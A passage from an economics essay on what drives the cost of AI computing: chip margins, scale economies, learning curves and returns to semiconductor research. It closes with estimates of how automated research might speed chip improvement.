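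Matching Nvidia's performance is harder, and a company that switches to its own chips has to come close to Nvidia's efficiency to keep the saving of $22,200. In Bernstein's breakdown, each 72-GPU rack needs $2.5 million of physical infrastructure, or about $35,000 per GPU. A chip that used twice as much power to do the same work would need roughly $35,000 more infrastructure, which is more than the saving.

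In-house chips could also help buyers who don't design their own, if the competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers. In November 2026, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share, and the company's interim chief executive largely avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

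The savings from lower margins are limited. If Nvidia's entire gross profit disappeared, Bernstein's data centre would cost 29% less and each dollar would buy 1.41 times as much computing capacity. Buyers could get that gain only once, and price-performance per chip has recently improved by more than that in a single year.

### What larger volume saves

The clearest economy of scale comes from the fixed cost of design. If F is that cost, c the constant cost of making one more chip and N the number made, then

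average cost = F ÷ N + c.

The table uses $10 billion for F and $6,400 for c.

| Chips made | Design cost per chip | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $106,400 |
| 1 million | $10,000 | $16,400 |
| 5 million | $2,000 | $8,400 |

The last row is close to the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units that Epoch AI assumes Nvidia will ship. Doubling the volume again would save another $1,000 per chip, about 3% of a $35,000 selling price, and the average cost cannot fall below $6,400 at any volume. The table probably overstates the saving, because Nvidia spread its $10 billion over several products. Masks, the patterned plates used to print a circuit on the wafer, are another fixed cost, but even a $50 million set would add only $10 per chip over 5 million chips.

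Fabs have much larger fixed costs. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of a leading one at tens of billions of dollars. If a fab costs $20 billion and processes 50,000 wafers a month for five years, the building and machines cost about $6,700 per wafer, or $13,300 at half that output. Once the fab is full, this cost per wafer stops falling, since more output requires another fab at a similar price.

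Making all 5 million Blackwell chips would take about 260,000 wafers, less than six months of this fab's output. A chip designer therefore gains more from sharing a foundry with other customers than from building its own fab.

New fabs have also become more expensive with each generation. According to Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a leading fab doubles about every four years. The cost of a transistor can still fall if each wafer holds enough additional transistors. But a firm needs more and more customers to fill a fab and get the economies of scale that make chips cheaper. Fewer firms can therefore afford to stay at the leading edge, which leaves buyers with fewer suppliers.

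Producers that make more chips also tend to get better yields, partly through experience. The gain is limited because yield cannot exceed 100%. At Epoch AI's wafer price, raising the die yield from 40% to 70% cuts the cost of a B200's two dies from about $1,330 to $760, and a perfect yield would cut it to about $530. Packaging has more room for improvement. If 95% of packages passed instead of 80%, losses would fall by about $750 per chip, which is 12% of the production cost but only 2% of the chip's price.

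The evidence for savings from larger data centres is weak. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply the same cost per megawatt at 200 megawatts and 1 GW. BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* gives an estimated cost of $12.9 billion for Colossus 1, a site of about 340 megawatts that Elon Musk's company xAI built. That is $38 million per megawatt, slightly less than Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 million. In Epoch AI's ownership model, the yearly cost per megawatt fell from $10.8 million to $8.5 million when the modelled site grew from 100 megawatts to 1 GW. But Epoch AI also changed the servers and several input prices, so the fall can't be attributed to size.

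A large site can share substations, cables, guards and planning work, but this saves money only on the third of the budget that isn't spent on computing equipment. If a larger site cut that third by 10%, the total would fall by about 3%.

### What larger volume makes dearer

Companies that order in bulk can usually negotiate lower prices, but less so when suppliers are few and already sell all they can make. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips and controls essentially all of the packaging process that Nvidia uses. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI reports that wafers, packaging and memory have all been in tight supply since 2023.

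Nvidia's purchase agreements secure its supply, but they have not protected it from rising costs, including those of memory. By October 2026 it had committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity over the following years, up from $279 billion three months earlier. It expected its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter because it was absorbing higher component costs on orders it had already priced. At the midpoint of that range, production costs per dollar of revenue would be about 13% higher than in the previous quarter. Nvidia planned to raise prices afterwards and said it might help suppliers pay for new capacity.

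A bottom-up estimate shows which parts matter most at current prices, but it can't predict such changes because it multiplies quantities by prices that the analyst takes as given. If AI companies doubled their orders, the B200's bill of materials would still list 192 gigabytes of memory at $15 per gigabyte. But if total spending on memory doubled and the elasticity of supply were 0.5, the price of memory would rise 59%. The chip's production cost would then rise by about $1,700, to $8,100, even before counting the higher cost of failed packages. Nvidia could absorb the increase, which would reduce its margin on a $35,000 chip from 82% to 77%, or pass it on to buyers. To predict the outcome, an analyst would also need to know how quickly memory makers can expand and how much buyers will pay.

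Land and construction have also become more expensive during the boom. The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, as reported by Exame, found that construction costs per megawatt in the United States and Canada rose 21% between its surveys of late 2024 and September 2026. It blamed supply constraints, specialised workers' wages and more expensive components. If construction makes up a third of a data centre's cost, the increase adds 7% to the total, about twice the 3% saving in the larger-site example. The price of land with available power in the main American markets rose 51% in 2026 alone.

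The price of that land reflects the shortage of grid connections. Buying more chips doesn't solve this, and a larger site needs more power in one place. A company can install its own generators, but Epoch AI expects that this would usually make the facility more expensive. If the company waits for the grid instead, billions of dollars of servers may sit idle.

Servers can stand idle even at a site that has power. Huang said that equipment typically took four to five months to get from the supply chain to useful work. A delay of four and a half months is 7.5% of a machine's useful life if that life is five years. Huang was presenting a product that he said would cut the delay to about one month, so he had reason to stress the problem.

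A very large training job is harder to keep running than a small one. All of its chips have to exchange results as they work, so a single failure can stop the whole job. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a job on 10,000 chips has a failure every 4.4 hours, and one on 100,000 chips has a failure every 26 minutes. If each failure wastes ten minutes of work, the smaller job loses about 4% of its time and the larger one more than a quarter. Engineers reduce these losses by keeping spare machines and saving the job's progress often, but both take up computing power.

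Most of the cost of a data centre is fixed, so lost time raises the cost of each useful operation almost in proportion. If the chips' useful work falls from 40% to 38% of their peak speed, each operation costs about 5% more, which more than cancels the 3% saved on a larger site. Owners can avoid most of this loss by running many separate jobs, because a failure then stops only one of them. A company that answers customers' questions with many copies of a model can therefore keep a huge site busy more easily than one that uses every chip to train a single model.

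## Production studies: whether making more makes it cheaper

A cost breakdown shows what a chip costs to make at one moment. To find out whether the cost falls as factories gain practice, economists follow a product for years and compare its unit cost with the number made so far. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane falls as a power of the number its plant has already built. In symbols, Wright's law is

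c = c₁ × Z^(−b),

where Z is cumulative production, c is the cost of the latest unit, c₁ is the cost of the first and b measures how strongly cost responds to experience. If Z doubles, cost becomes c₁ × (2Z)^(−b), which is 2^(−b) times what it was before. The starting point cancels out, so every doubling takes off the same percentage:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b).

An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, and an exponent of 0.15 gives about 10%.

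How fast cost falls each year depends on how often cumulative output doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, cost falls 20% a year if cumulative output doubles every year, and after nine years it is 13% of its original level. If cumulative output doubles every three years, cost falls 7.2% a year and is 51% of its original level after nine years. A dollar buys 25% more each year in the first case and 7.7% more in the second.

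Under Wright's law, a factory with constant output cuts its costs more slowly each year, because each doubling of its cumulative output takes longer. After its first year, it needs one more year to double its total, then two years, then four. Costs fall at a steady yearly rate only if output keeps growing.

### What chipmakers learn

In chipmaking, learning mostly means that more of the chips work. According to Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), as many as 90% of chips can be faulty early in a product's life, and fewer than 10% later. Such an improvement would cut the cost of each working chip to about a ninth. For years the usual figure for the industry's learning rate was 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 US Department of Commerce study, which had compared prices with total output from 1964 to 1975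 and controlled for nothing else.

Irwin and Klenow used quarterly prices and shipments for 32 makers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, from 1974 to 1992. The data covered seven generations of chips. They had no figures for costs, so they inferred each firm's cost from the price and the firm's market share s:

cost = price × (1 − s ÷ 1.8),

where 1.8 is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls 1%. The cost in this formula is net of the future savings a firm expects from the experience of making one more chip. By the formula, a firm that has the market to itself has a cost equal to 44% of the price, while a firm with an 18% share has a cost equal to 90%. The arrival of competitors could therefore halve the price of a new chip without any fall in cost, and a study that used prices alone would mistake this for learning.

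With this correction, the learning rate ranged from 10% to 27% and averaged 20%. Irwin and Klenow also measured how much firms learned from each other. Their model defines a firm's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everyone else's. They estimated that fraction at about 0.3, with no clear difference between rivals at home and abroad, so a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip as from a competitor making one.

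Competitors together make far more chips, however. Suppose a firm has made 10 of every 100 chips in the world. Its experience is 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from other firms. If it doubles its own total while the others make no more chips, its experience rises to 47 and its cost falls by about 7%. The whole industry has to double its cumulative output for the firm's cost to fall by the full 20%.

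Little of this experience carried over to new products. Making one generation of DRAM lowered the cost of the next by a meaningful amount in only two of seven cases. In the 64-kilobit generation, seven firms without DRAM experience entered the market successfully while five others left it. Each generation also stored four times as many bits as the one before. That gain came from new designs and processes, which a learning curve for a single generation does not capture.

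The estimates for single products changed sharply when Irwin and Klenow added a time trend to allow for progress that would have happened anyway. The learning rate for the 1-megabit chip dropped from 18% to 1%, and the rate for the 4-megabit chip rose from 19% to 32%, although the average fell only from 20% to 18%. They also lacked data on research spending after production began, so some of the savings they credit to practice may have come from research. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later analysis of quarterly DRAM data, reports smaller learning effects after allowing for firms that make several products at once. It also finds that firms learn most at the start of a product's life.

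Foundries make most AI processors under contract. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) studied foundries in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, first issued in 2024, using confidential data for 2004 to 2019. They estimated how buyers choose between foundries, then worked back from prices to the cost of making each type of chip. They found a learning rate of around 22%, close to the rate for memory chips.

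In contrast to the DRAM results, experience with one manufacturing technology also lowered the cost of others in the same foundry. Foundries in different countries also learned from each other, and Goldberg and colleagues estimated a much smaller learning effect when they ignored this. They suspect that buyers such as Nvidia, which deal with foundries in several countries, carry knowledge from one foundry to another. The model has only one producer per country, so it cannot separate learning across borders from learning between firms.

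Forecasts depend on whether experience carries over. If it does, a foundry can start a new process at a lower cost, but its cumulative output is already large and takes a long time to double. If it doesn't, cumulative output doubles quickly at first, but each new product starts at a high cost again.

### Volume or time

Costs might also fall over time regardless of how much firms produce. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two ideas using 10 to 39 years of annual data for each of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors. It generalised Moore's law to mean that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. It then fitted each law to the data up to some past date and compared the forecasts with actual costs after that date.

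Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based on annual rather than cumulative output, which represented economies of scale, did slightly worse over short periods. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also reports only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

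Forecasts from Wright's law would be less accurate in practice than in Nagy and colleagues' test, because the test used actual production figures for later years, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

The two laws perform so similarly for a mathematical reason, which an earlier researcher, Sahal, had pointed out. Suppose that cost falls exponentially with time and cumulative production grows exponentially:

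c = c₀ × e^(−mt) and Z = Z₀ × e^(gt).

The second equation gives t = ln(Z ÷ Z₀) ÷ g. Substituting this into the first gives

c = c₀ × (Z ÷ Z₀)^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law with b = m ÷ g. The cost in this example depends only on time, but it still produces a perfect learning curve. In almost all of Nagy and colleagues' data, cumulative production did grow roughly exponentially, and the exponents they measured were close to m ÷ g.

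The apparent learning rate then depends on how fast demand grows. If a chip's cost falls 20% a year for reasons unrelated to output, and cumulative output doubles every year, an analyst will find a learning rate of 20%. If cumulative output doubles every two years instead, the same annual fall in cost will look like a learning rate of 36%.

The same algebra has come up in the debate about self-improving AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentioned Moore's law as a possible example of increasing returns to effort, but noted that the industry was also putting in more resources. Ben Hoffman replied in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that Wright's law also produces Moore's law when production grows exponentially, which suggests that progress came from growing effort. That is possible, but the algebra is equally consistent with costs that fall regardless of production.

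An analyst can include both time and cumulative output in one equation, but if the two have always grown together, the analyst can't tell how much each contributed to the change in cost. Nagy and colleagues tried a combined model that the economist William Nordhaus had proposed. It fitted past data well but made such large forecasting errors that they left it out of the final comparison.

### Cheaper chips also raise demand

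Even if output and time had moved separately, low cost could still cause high volume. When chips get cheaper for any reason, people buy more of them, and cumulative production rises. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses a simple model by Nordhaus to show how this effect distorts a measured learning rate.

Let a be the rate at which cost falls regardless of output, d the rate at which demand grows regardless of price, and ε the elasticity of demand. If price equals cost and production grows exponentially, a graph of cost against cumulative output gives

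measured exponent = (a + b × d) ÷ (ε × a + d),

where b is the true exponent. When a is zero, the measured exponent equals b. When it isn't, the result can be badly wrong. Take a technology with no learning at all (b = 0), and let a = 0.20 a year, d = 0.10 and ε = 1.5. The measured exponent is 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.5, which looks like a learning rate of 29%. A government that paid for extra production on the strength of this figure would get no fall in cost.

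### Evidence from wartime factories

To get around this problem, Lafond and colleagues studied American military production in the Second World War. The government bought what the armed forces needed with little regard to cost, so lower costs were not the main reason for higher output. Production also rose and fell with the war, which made its effect on costs easier to separate from the effect of time. Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, went into production in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month in September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Economies of scale can't explain this, because they should have shrunk along with output.

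Lafond and colleagues compiled three datasets. The learning rates in the table follow from the exponents they report, and the last column shows how much of the fall in cost their time trend doesn't explain.

| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of fall due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit (152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles) | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 67% |
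| Unit cost (523 military products) | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices (7 branches of the War Department) | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 46% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress each account for roughly half of the fall in costs, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports the same result. The study is good evidence that higher volume can itself reduce costs. But when the estimates control for time, the learning rates for total costs and prices are much lower than the roughly 20% found in the chip studies.

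The learning rate was highest for labour, but this may partly reflect new machinery. Lafond and colleagues cite the economist Thompson, who studied the Liberty cargo ships and found that most of the improvement in labour productivity came from additional capital. The result for contract prices is also fragile, because the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues gave each branch its own time trend, although the new estimate was too imprecise to rule out their original figure.

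They also had to estimate how much factories had produced before the war. Under plausible alternative assumptions, outside progress accounted for up to about 70% of the fall in cost, which still leaves a substantial role for experience.

Wartime factories mostly mass-produced weapons with fixed designs, while chip companies replace their designs every few years. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research, so their measure of experience includes any research that grew along with production.

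### What counts as experience for an AI chip

AI processors share fabs with phone chips and ordinary computer processors. Goldberg and colleagues' results suggest that a foundry learns from all of this work, so making other chips also lowers the cost of AI chips. If AI chips make up a share s of the relevant cumulative output, doubling their total while the rest stays constant multiplies that output by only 1 + s. With a learning rate of 20%, the cost falls by 3% for a hypothetical share of 10% and by 8% for a share of 30%.

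AI chips probably account for a much higher share of the relevant experience in advanced packaging and in stacking memory chips into HBM than in making logic dies. Suppose that their share is 100% in packaging, 30% in memory and 10% in logic, and that the remaining parts get no cheaper. With the cost shares in Epoch AI's breakdown of the B200, and failed packages counted under packaging, doubling cumulative AI output would then reduce the production cost by about 11%. The experience shares are invented, but the cost will fall by less than 20% as long as some of the production is shared with other products.

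Epoch AI's figures imply that perfect yields in both dies and packages would cut the cost of a B200 by about a fifth. This is the same saving that one doubling of cumulative production would bring at a 20% learning rate, and each design can achieve it only once. The total gains from learning could be larger, because memory makers may have savings of their own and experience can also speed up production.

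### How much of the price trend learning could explain

Price-performance grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. The next table shows how much of this growth could come from learning if sellers cut prices in line with costs. It includes a learning rate of 10% because the wartime estimates that account for the passage of time range from 4% to 14%. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale.

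| Learning rate | Time for relevant experience to double | Yearly gain in compute per dollar | Share of the 49% trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 year | 25% | 56% |
| 20% | 3 years | 8% | 19% |
| 10% | 1 year | 11% | 26% |
| 10% | 3 years | 4% | 9% |

At a learning rate of 20%, relevant experience would have to grow about 3.5-fold every year to explain the whole trend. Cumulative spending on AI chips, counted from the start of 2023, came close to this, growing about threefold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. But that count leaves out all earlier AI chips and everything else the same foundries made. A foundry can't triple its total experience every year, because a new fab takes years to build.

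The timing also doesn't fit an explanation based mainly on learning. Average performance per dollar fell slightly during 2023, when cumulative output was growing very quickly, and rose sharply only with the move to Blackwell. However, Nvidia's costs may have fallen before then without lowering prices, because it could keep the savings as profit.

The H100 gives a more direct comparison because its design stayed the same. In Epoch AI's records, its price fell about 7% a year between 2023 and 2025. If learning caused all of that fall and had the same effect on other chips, it would account for about 18% of the overall trend. The true share could be higher if Nvidia kept some of the savings, or lower if it cut the price because newer chips were coming.

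Learning therefore probably accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the recent trend. For it to account for more than half, the learning rate would have to be 20% and relevant experience would have to double every year. That might be possible in packaging, where AI chips dominate, but is unlikely for the logic dies and memory, which share much of their production with other products.

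## Research accounts: whether more thinking makes chips cheaper

Practice in the factory probably explains only a small part of the recent gain in compute per dollar. Research is the most likely source of much of the rest, since engineers had to invent smaller transistors, faster circuits and denser memory before any factory could make them. Estimating r, the returns to research, requires data on how fast chips improved and how much research went into them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the two for Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

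### Counting the researchers

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain the count, which runs from 1971 to 2014. They started with the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also research other products, so Bloom and colleagues included only part of each conglomerate's budget, based on the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors.

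They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. If budgets and salaries both double, the number stays the same. The budgets also pay for machines and materials, so the number is not a headcount.

They measured progress by the number of transistors on a processor, which they assumed doubled every two years throughout. That is 35% a year with continuous compounding, or 41% from one year to the next. Research effort meanwhile rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Since 18 times as many researchers produced the same growth rate, each contributed an eighteenth as much to it. By this measure, research productivity fell 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

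### Two headlines from the same data

The same figures look far more encouraging as a comparison of doublings. In those 43 years, density doubled 21.5 times and research effort doubled 4.2 times, so

r = 21.5 ÷ 4.2 = 5.1.

Dividing the growth rates, 35% by 6.8%, gives the same answer. Strictly, r refers to cumulative research, but this grows at the same rate as yearly research once yearly research has grown at a steady rate for long enough.

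If r is 5, cumulative research has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, for density to double, so each doubling takes about 15% more research than the one before. Over 21 doublings, this compounds to about 19-fold, close to the rise that Bloom and colleagues measured. Ideas have become harder to find, but the difficulty has grown much more slowly than chip density.

Bloom and colleagues express the relation as

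growth rate of density = α × A^(−β) × S,

where A is density, S is the effective number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. They estimate β at 0.2, and r in this model is 1 ÷ β. If the number of researchers had stopped rising at some point, density would have had to double five more times before its growth rate halved. That would have taken about 14 years, compared with ten years for the same five doublings on the historical trend.

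Chips had the weakest diminishing returns of all the cases for which Bloom and colleagues report a reliable decline in research productivity. For the American economy as a whole, they put β at 3.4, which implies an r of about 0.3. Productivity per chip researcher fell quickly because the industry added researchers so quickly. Bloom and colleagues attribute that hiring to high demand for better chips.

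In *Must-Read* (DeLong, 2017), the economist Brad DeLong objected to the word "harder". He pointed out that chips had become tens of millions of times as dense since the early 1970s, and was not surprised that doubling that density again would take 25 times as many researchers (the figure in an early draft). In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculated the change in research productivity under two definitions of an idea. It fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each adds a fixed number.

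This objection affects the headline claim but not r, which compares growth in density with growth in effort and can be calculated without a unit for ideas. Bloom and colleagues accept that their unit is a convention, and that a more accurate title might have been about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

A more serious problem is that r, like a learning rate, is a ratio of two exponential trends, which doesn't show that one caused the other. Engineers plainly caused much of the progress, but r also includes any improvement in chips over the same period that had other causes.

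### Which firms' research counts

Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation for several sets of firms. The last column of the table shows 35% divided by the growth of effort for each set.

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Only the semiconductor share of each firm's research | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
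| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and newer specialised firms | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| All research by chip firms, with the same half weights | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, semiconductor share | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, semiconductor share | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The estimates for Intel mostly reflect its growth from a small company into a very large one. In 1971, Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research, and it could build on what everyone else had learned. The industry-wide estimates of r, from 4.6 to 7.3, are a better guide to what research as a whole achieved.

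The narrow count leaves out most of what Intel spent in later years, because semiconductor patents fell from 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8% by 2010. Much of the excluded work may have been on processor design, which does little for transistor density but a lot for computing speed.

The blog Nintil suggested that Intel may have distorted the results by becoming less efficient. Intel's research spending grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while that of its rival AMD grew only 2.4-fold, yet AMD later improved its processors faster. But AMD was catching up with Intel, and it had handed manufacturing to TSMC, whose research doesn't appear in AMD's budget.

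Nintil therefore recalculated the increase using only TSMC and the equipment makers, which develop manufacturing processes but don't design processors. These companies' effective research rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil noted that this is about the same as the narrow estimate and concluded that Bloom and colleagues' result stands.

The two figures cover very different periods, though. An 8-fold rise in 20 years is growth of about 10.5% a year, more than twice the rate in the narrow estimate. If density still grew 35% a year, r was only 3.3. That estimate may be too low, because TSMC was a young company in 1995 and its budget grew from a small base, as Intel's had. But r may also have fallen since the 1970s.

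Guzey and colleagues tried to remove the entire rise in research effort. They started with the narrow count, which reduces the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold, and then supposed that half of the remaining semiconductor research now concerns solar cells, sensors and other devices, which reduces it to 4-fold. To remove the rest, they supposed that the most gifted engineers had left for software, so that the average chip researcher produced a quarter as many ideas. Finally, they supposed that ageing, bureaucratic firms had made the work twice as hard, which would mean that effective effort had fallen by half.

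Guzey and colleagues offered this as an exercise to show how fragile the result is, and said it was implausible that effort had stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone believes that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. They had also argued that budgets already reflect talent, since weaker researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay varies nearly enough to reflect differences in talent. In 1976, for example, Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned about $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 1.2 times the average for male graduates.

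These corrections raise estimates of r. With a 4-fold rise in effort, 2 doublings of research produced 21.5 doublings of density, which makes r almost 11. If the field lost talent or its firms became sluggish, researchers of constant quality in well-run laboratories would have achieved more than the record shows. A forecaster who expects new money to go to the same firms and the same pool of engineers shouldn't correct for lost talent or sluggish firms, because the extra spending would meet the same problems.

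### Transistors and computing power

Buyers of compute want speed per dollar, and transistor density is an imperfect guide to it. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), the cost of each logic gate (a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation) stopped falling at the pace of Moore's law at about the 28-nanometre generation of chips, while density kept pace until about the 14-nanometre generation.

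Growth in microprocessor performance slowed even earlier. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again*, a blog post about falling research productivity, cites textbook data showing that performance grew 52% a year from 1984 to 2003, then 23% a year until 2011 and 9% a year until 2014. Transistors kept shrinking after 2003, but smaller transistors no longer used proportionally less power, so designers couldn't keep raising clock speeds. By Soft Machines' estimate, the research spending needed to double performance rose about 18% a year after inflation.

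These figures give a much lower r. Over the whole period, performance grew about 33% a year, compounded continuously. If the research cost of a doubling rose 18% a year, or 16.6% compounded continuously, r was about 2. Soft Machines calls its calculation crude, and it adjusts budgets for general inflation instead of researchers' wages, which somewhat overstates the growth in research effort.

Soft Machines' conclusion that exponential growth in computing power was over was roughly right for processors that work through one task at a time. But AI developers use chips that do thousands of calculations side by side, and those have kept improving. Epoch AI found that the price-performance of GPUs grew 33% a year between 2006 and 2021, or 28% with continuous compounding. If research effort grew at Bloom and colleagues' 6.8%, r was about 4.1 for these chips. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could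 speed up its own development, made a similar estimate in 2023. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, gives his estimate of r as 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1.

| Progress measured by | Research measured by | Period | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Main firms (Bloom and colleagues) | 1971–2014 | 5.1 |
| Transistor density | TSMC and equipment makers (Nintil) | 1995–2015 | 3.3 |
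| Microprocessor performance | Industry budgets (Soft Machines) | 1984–2014 | 2.0 |
| GPU price-performance | Bloom and colleagues' growth rate | 2006–2021 | 4.1 |
| GPU price-performance | Davidson's estimate | 2006–2022 | 5.2 |

The two GPU estimates are the closest to what an AI developer pays for. They also reflect the most influences besides research, because price depends on the seller's profit margin and the factory's experience too. If learning from production accounted for the same tenth to a quarter of the gain as in recent years, removing it would lower an r of 4.1 to between 3.1 and 3.7. Density is less affected, because a factory that gets better at making a chip produces more working copies, each with the same number of transistors.

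The correction could also be too large, because the effect measured in the learning studies may include some gains that came from research rather than practice. Subtracting that effect would then remove part of what r is supposed to measure.

Ideas from other fields, such as materials science, can also bias an estimate of r. If outside research grew as fast as the industry's own, the ratio of growth rates stays the same. If it grew faster, some of the five doublings came from work that the chip budgets don't include. Bloom and colleagues argue that such help can't undermine their own conclusion, because it would make chip researchers look more productive, and they found that productivity fell.

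### From research budgets to thinking

All of these estimates describe research as a bundle of people, machines and materials. AI systems could greatly increase the supply of thinking without supplying more clean rooms or test wafers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, try to isolate that part. Their paper, which they call a rough research note, comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It starts with an r of about 5 for all inputs and adjusts it in three steps:

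| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| All research inputs | about 5 |
| Count only human thinking, assumed to be 60% of inputs | about 3 |
| Add the gain from training more capable AI on better chips | about 6 |
| Allow for research getting harder as the easy gains run out | about 4 |

The starting value is reasonable for the industry as a whole, but given the lower estimates for recent decades, 3 or 4 would seem just as reasonable. Starting from 3.3 and keeping the other steps in proportion would give a final value of 2.6 instead of 4.

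The step from 5 to 3 multiplies r by thinking's share of the inputs. That is correct if research effort has the form

effort = L^0.6 × K^0.4,

where L is thinking and K is everything else. Doubling L alone multiplies effort by 2^0.6, and an r of 5 turns this into 2^3, or three doublings of performance. Davidson and colleagues assume the 60% and don't derive it from data. A share of 40% would give an r of 2, and a share of 80% would give 4.

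The form of the equation matters more than the share. It allows thinking to replace experiments indefinitely, so that a laboratory with a fixed number of test wafers could keep improving chips at the same r by thinking harder about each result. Suppose instead that thinking is a poor substitute:

effort = 1 ÷ (0.6 ÷ L + 0.4 ÷ K).

When L and K both start at 1, this equation also gives an r of 3 for a small increase in thinking. The table shows the effect of much larger increases with K fixed.

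| Increase in thinking | Doublings of performance if r stays at 3 | Doublings if thinking is a poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| × 2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| × 10 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| × 100 | 19.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.6 |

In the second case, r falls to about 0.65 by the time thinking has increased tenfold. But 6.6 doublings would still make chips almost 100 times better, so there could be large gains before a shortage of experiments stopped the process. These numbers are invented, and we can't tell from past data which equation is closer to the truth, because spending on researchers and spending on their equipment have grown together.

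Whether more thinking makes chips cheaper probably depends on the kind of research. A designer can test a new circuit in simulation, but an engineer developing a smaller transistor has to make some and measure them. The former Intel employee who disputed Yudkowsky's figures in 2008 drew the same distinction. The equipment for these physical experiments is also becoming more expensive, as Rock's law describes.

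*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for research on AI algorithms. If more capable AI and computing power for experiments are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, a shortage of computing power holds back progress however capable the AI becomes. In chip manufacturing, the scarce input would be time on machines in a fab, which is harder to expand than time on a computer.

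Davidson and colleagues next raise r from 3 to 6 by changing what it measures. Better chips let a developer both run more copies of an AI system and train a more capable one. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the size of a training run produces one to two doublings of the useful output from each operation, and they use the lower figure. Each doubling of chip performance then counts as two doublings of AI research capacity. The higher figure would raise r from 3 to 9.

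Including that step may be right when estimating how quickly AI could improve itself, but it doesn't help a buyer judge whether research makes compute cheaper, because a better-trained model doesn't increase the number of operations a dollar buys. The step also assumes that developers retrain their models on the new chips and have enough data to benefit.

The last adjustment, from 6 to 4, is a judgement with no calculation behind it. It assumes that r is falling, not just that each doubling takes more research than the last. Nintil's figures for 1995 to 2015 and the slowdown in microprocessors both fit that assumption. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate can't test it, because they assume a constant growth rate for density. Without the step for more capable AI, the same one-third reduction takes r from 3 to 2, which is the figure in this chain that best matches the cost of compute. Davidson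 and colleagues would go somewhat lower, in deference to experts who think current chip technology is close to physical limits, and past values of r can't be used to predict what happens near those limits.

### How fast the extra research arrives

An r estimated from decades of data reflects gradual growth in research, in which universities had time to train engineers and firms had time to build laboratories. A sudden increase probably achieves less, because teams duplicate each other's work and firms compete for the same people. Economists represent this with another exponent, λ, making the pace of progress proportional to current research effort raised to the power λ. Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 1 and check their results with 0.75. Doubling research effort overnight would double the pace of progress if λ is 1 and raise it by 68% if λ is 0.75.

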